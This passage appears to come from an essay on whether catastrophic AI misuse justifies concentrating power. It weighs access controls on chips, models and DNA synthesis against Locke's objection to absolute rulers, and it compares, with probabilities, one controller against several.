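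Those ten would include people the state could not punish, such as a man who plans to die or a poisoner whom nobody can trace. The state has to act against them before they attack. Bostrom notes that states today lack surveillance reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes. He thinks civilisation would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world to be able to stop any such weapon.

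### Keeping the means out of reach

Preventing access is a form of deterrence by denial, and it works as well on a suicidal attacker as on a cautious one. Hendrycks and colleagues use threats for one group and denial for another. Superpowers can restrain each other's *intent* by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments should limit their *capabilities*. They propose three ways to do it:

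- **Controlling chips.** Sellers would need a licence that records every advanced AI chip and who has it. A chip could estimate its own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if smugglers took it abroad.
- **Guarding models.** Companies would protect the files that contain a trained AI against thieves and their own staff. Governments would agree that nobody may publish a model with the skill of an expert virologist.
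- **Restricting use.** Public AI systems would refuse dangerous requests and filter their answers. Virologists could get fuller access by proving who they were.

Every safeguard misses some attacks, so the idea is to use several. If four safeguards each stopped 80% of attempts independently, about one attempt in 600 would get through. But an attacker who found one trick that defeated several of them would succeed much more often, and someone with a stolen copy of the model could ignore the filters.

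Some of the most useful limits have nothing to do with AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. An attacker who got a perfect plan from a chatbot would still have to get past a company's checks.

Limits of this kind concentrate control, but only narrowly. A company that sells DNA can refuse an order without having any power over what people write or how they vote. Rival states can also enforce such limits without a common ruler. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons that thieves might otherwise have taken. The two governments could cooperate because neither wanted terrorists to get these materials.

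Access limits fail when the inputs are common. Uranium is relatively easy to control because enriching it is slow and expensive, whereas nobody could have controlled glass and batteries. AI chips are more like uranium today, but Felix's second step implies that this may change. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips now and the number halved every year, it would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to look for small server rooms instead of giant datacentres. He concludes that governments should act early, because the longer they wait, the more intrusive enforcement has to be.

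The limits also do nothing about models that anyone can already download, or about people with legitimate access, such as the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that protecting models against the most capable states is implausible. They call nonproliferation a way to gain time for governments to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen power grids. If governments use that time well, step 3 becomes less true.

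### Polecats, foxes and lions

The English philosopher John Locke made the classic objection to concentrated power in reply to people who reasoned as Hobbes did. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), written a generation after *Leviathan*, he agreed that people need a common judge but denied that an absolute monarch could be one. A subject whom the monarch wrongs has nobody to appeal to, so the two are still in the state of nature, and the monarch now has an army. Locke writes in section 93 that people who accept this bargain take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

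Locke later adds that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person exposed to 100,000 separate men. This is surely right if each of the 100,000 can do only as much harm as one man with a sword, but much less obvious if each could release a plague. The first three steps of the argument for concentration amount to saying that AI will make some individuals, Locke's foxes, as dangerous as lions. Someone who doubts those steps has good reason to side with Locke.

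A supporter of concentrated control can also reply that a single controller is easier to hold to account than many hidden attackers. Everyone knows who the ruler is and where he lives, he has a great deal to lose, and a constitution can set out which lines he must not cross. He therefore meets three of the four conditions for deterrence better than almost any terrorist does. The fourth, which is harder to meet, is that the people he wrongs can still hit back after he has moved against them. In a working democracy they can, because he cannot quickly abolish the courts, the next election or the army's willingness to disobey him. All of these depend on his needing other people's cooperation. A ruler whose AI could do the work of his soldiers and officials would need it much less, so the reply becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable.

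A commenter on Felix's post goes further, arguing that rulers exploited ordinary people with impunity until firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that the masses will keep political power only while they can threaten the powerful. He therefore thinks it is good that small groups can harm the strongest, as long as they cannot defeat them. This history is too simple, since some well-armed populations have lived under tyrants and some fairly free ones have had few guns. The proposal also has the weakness that made mutual deterrence fail, because a weapon that lets citizens threaten a tyrant also lets the apocalyptic residual attack the citizens.

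Felix hopes that concentrated power would be tolerable even at its worst. If AI makes goods extremely cheap, a few kind people among the controllers could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up little themselves. They could protect that arrangement by threatening the other controllers with the same weapons, as in Cold War deterrence, and this might work with only a handful of controllers. His commenter replies that many people also enjoy dominating others, and that North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from foreigners but do nothing for its citizens.

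*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes further, arguing that competition for power corrupts people but secure power "probably purifies" them, because a ruler with nothing to fear and an honest AI adviser has no reason to be cruel. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10%. Locke scoffed at the idea that absolute power "purifies men's blood" and advised anyone who believed it to read some history. The author replies that history does not apply because no past ruler was ever secure, but that makes the claim almost impossible to test.

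Even if his figure is right, its implications depend on how often the world has to take the risk. Suppose widely available AI brings a 0.5% chance of catastrophe every year, which adds up to about 5% over ten years and about 39% over a century. Accepting a 5% risk once, for a ruler who then prevents all other catastrophes, looks better over the century. But if a new ruler takes over every twenty years and each brings another 5% risk, the total over a century is about 23%, and the advantage is much smaller.

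### One controller or several

Concentrated control can mean control by one body or by several. If several bodies share control, each may be able to act alone, as the nuclear powers can, or they may have to agree before any of them can act. Suppose that any controller has a 5% chance of wanting to abuse the technology and a 90% chance of supporting action against a real attacker, and that five controllers decide independently.

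| Arrangement | Chance of abuse | Chance of acting against a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 5% | 90% |
| Five, each able to act alone | 23% | almost 100% |
| Five, three of whom must agree | 0.1% | 99% |
| Five, all of whom must agree | almost none | 59% |

More controllers make abuse more likely if each can act alone and much less likely if they must act together. But requiring everyone to agree would let one member block a justified response, which is why the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy denied members a veto over punishment.

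Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single project that aims at a monopoly on powerful AI, because they expect that China would respond while the United States was building one. They would instead let several states have powerful AI and keep it from terrorists. This protects each state from the others but does little to protect citizens from their own government. Locke's remedy is still relevant to that problem. He wanted an assembly to make laws that its own members had to obey, and other people to carry them out. Applied to AI, that might mean that the officials who run a powerful system could not also change the rules for its use.

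Most writers who favour concentration accept some sharing of control. The author who thinks that power purifies would still prefer a small cooperative group to one person, preferably under democratic direction. He also suggests that the surveillance needed to stop new weapons might use AI systems that anyone could check and that would answer questions about security without revealing private information. Nobody has built such a system on the scale he has in mind.

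*Resilience via fragmented power* argues for sharing control but acknowledges that democracies are slow and that backup systems need more hardware. Sharing control also works only if the controllers would fail independently. Five officials may behave like one controller if the same president can dismiss them all or if they all take advice from the same AI. The chance of abuse would then be closer to 5% than to 0.1%.
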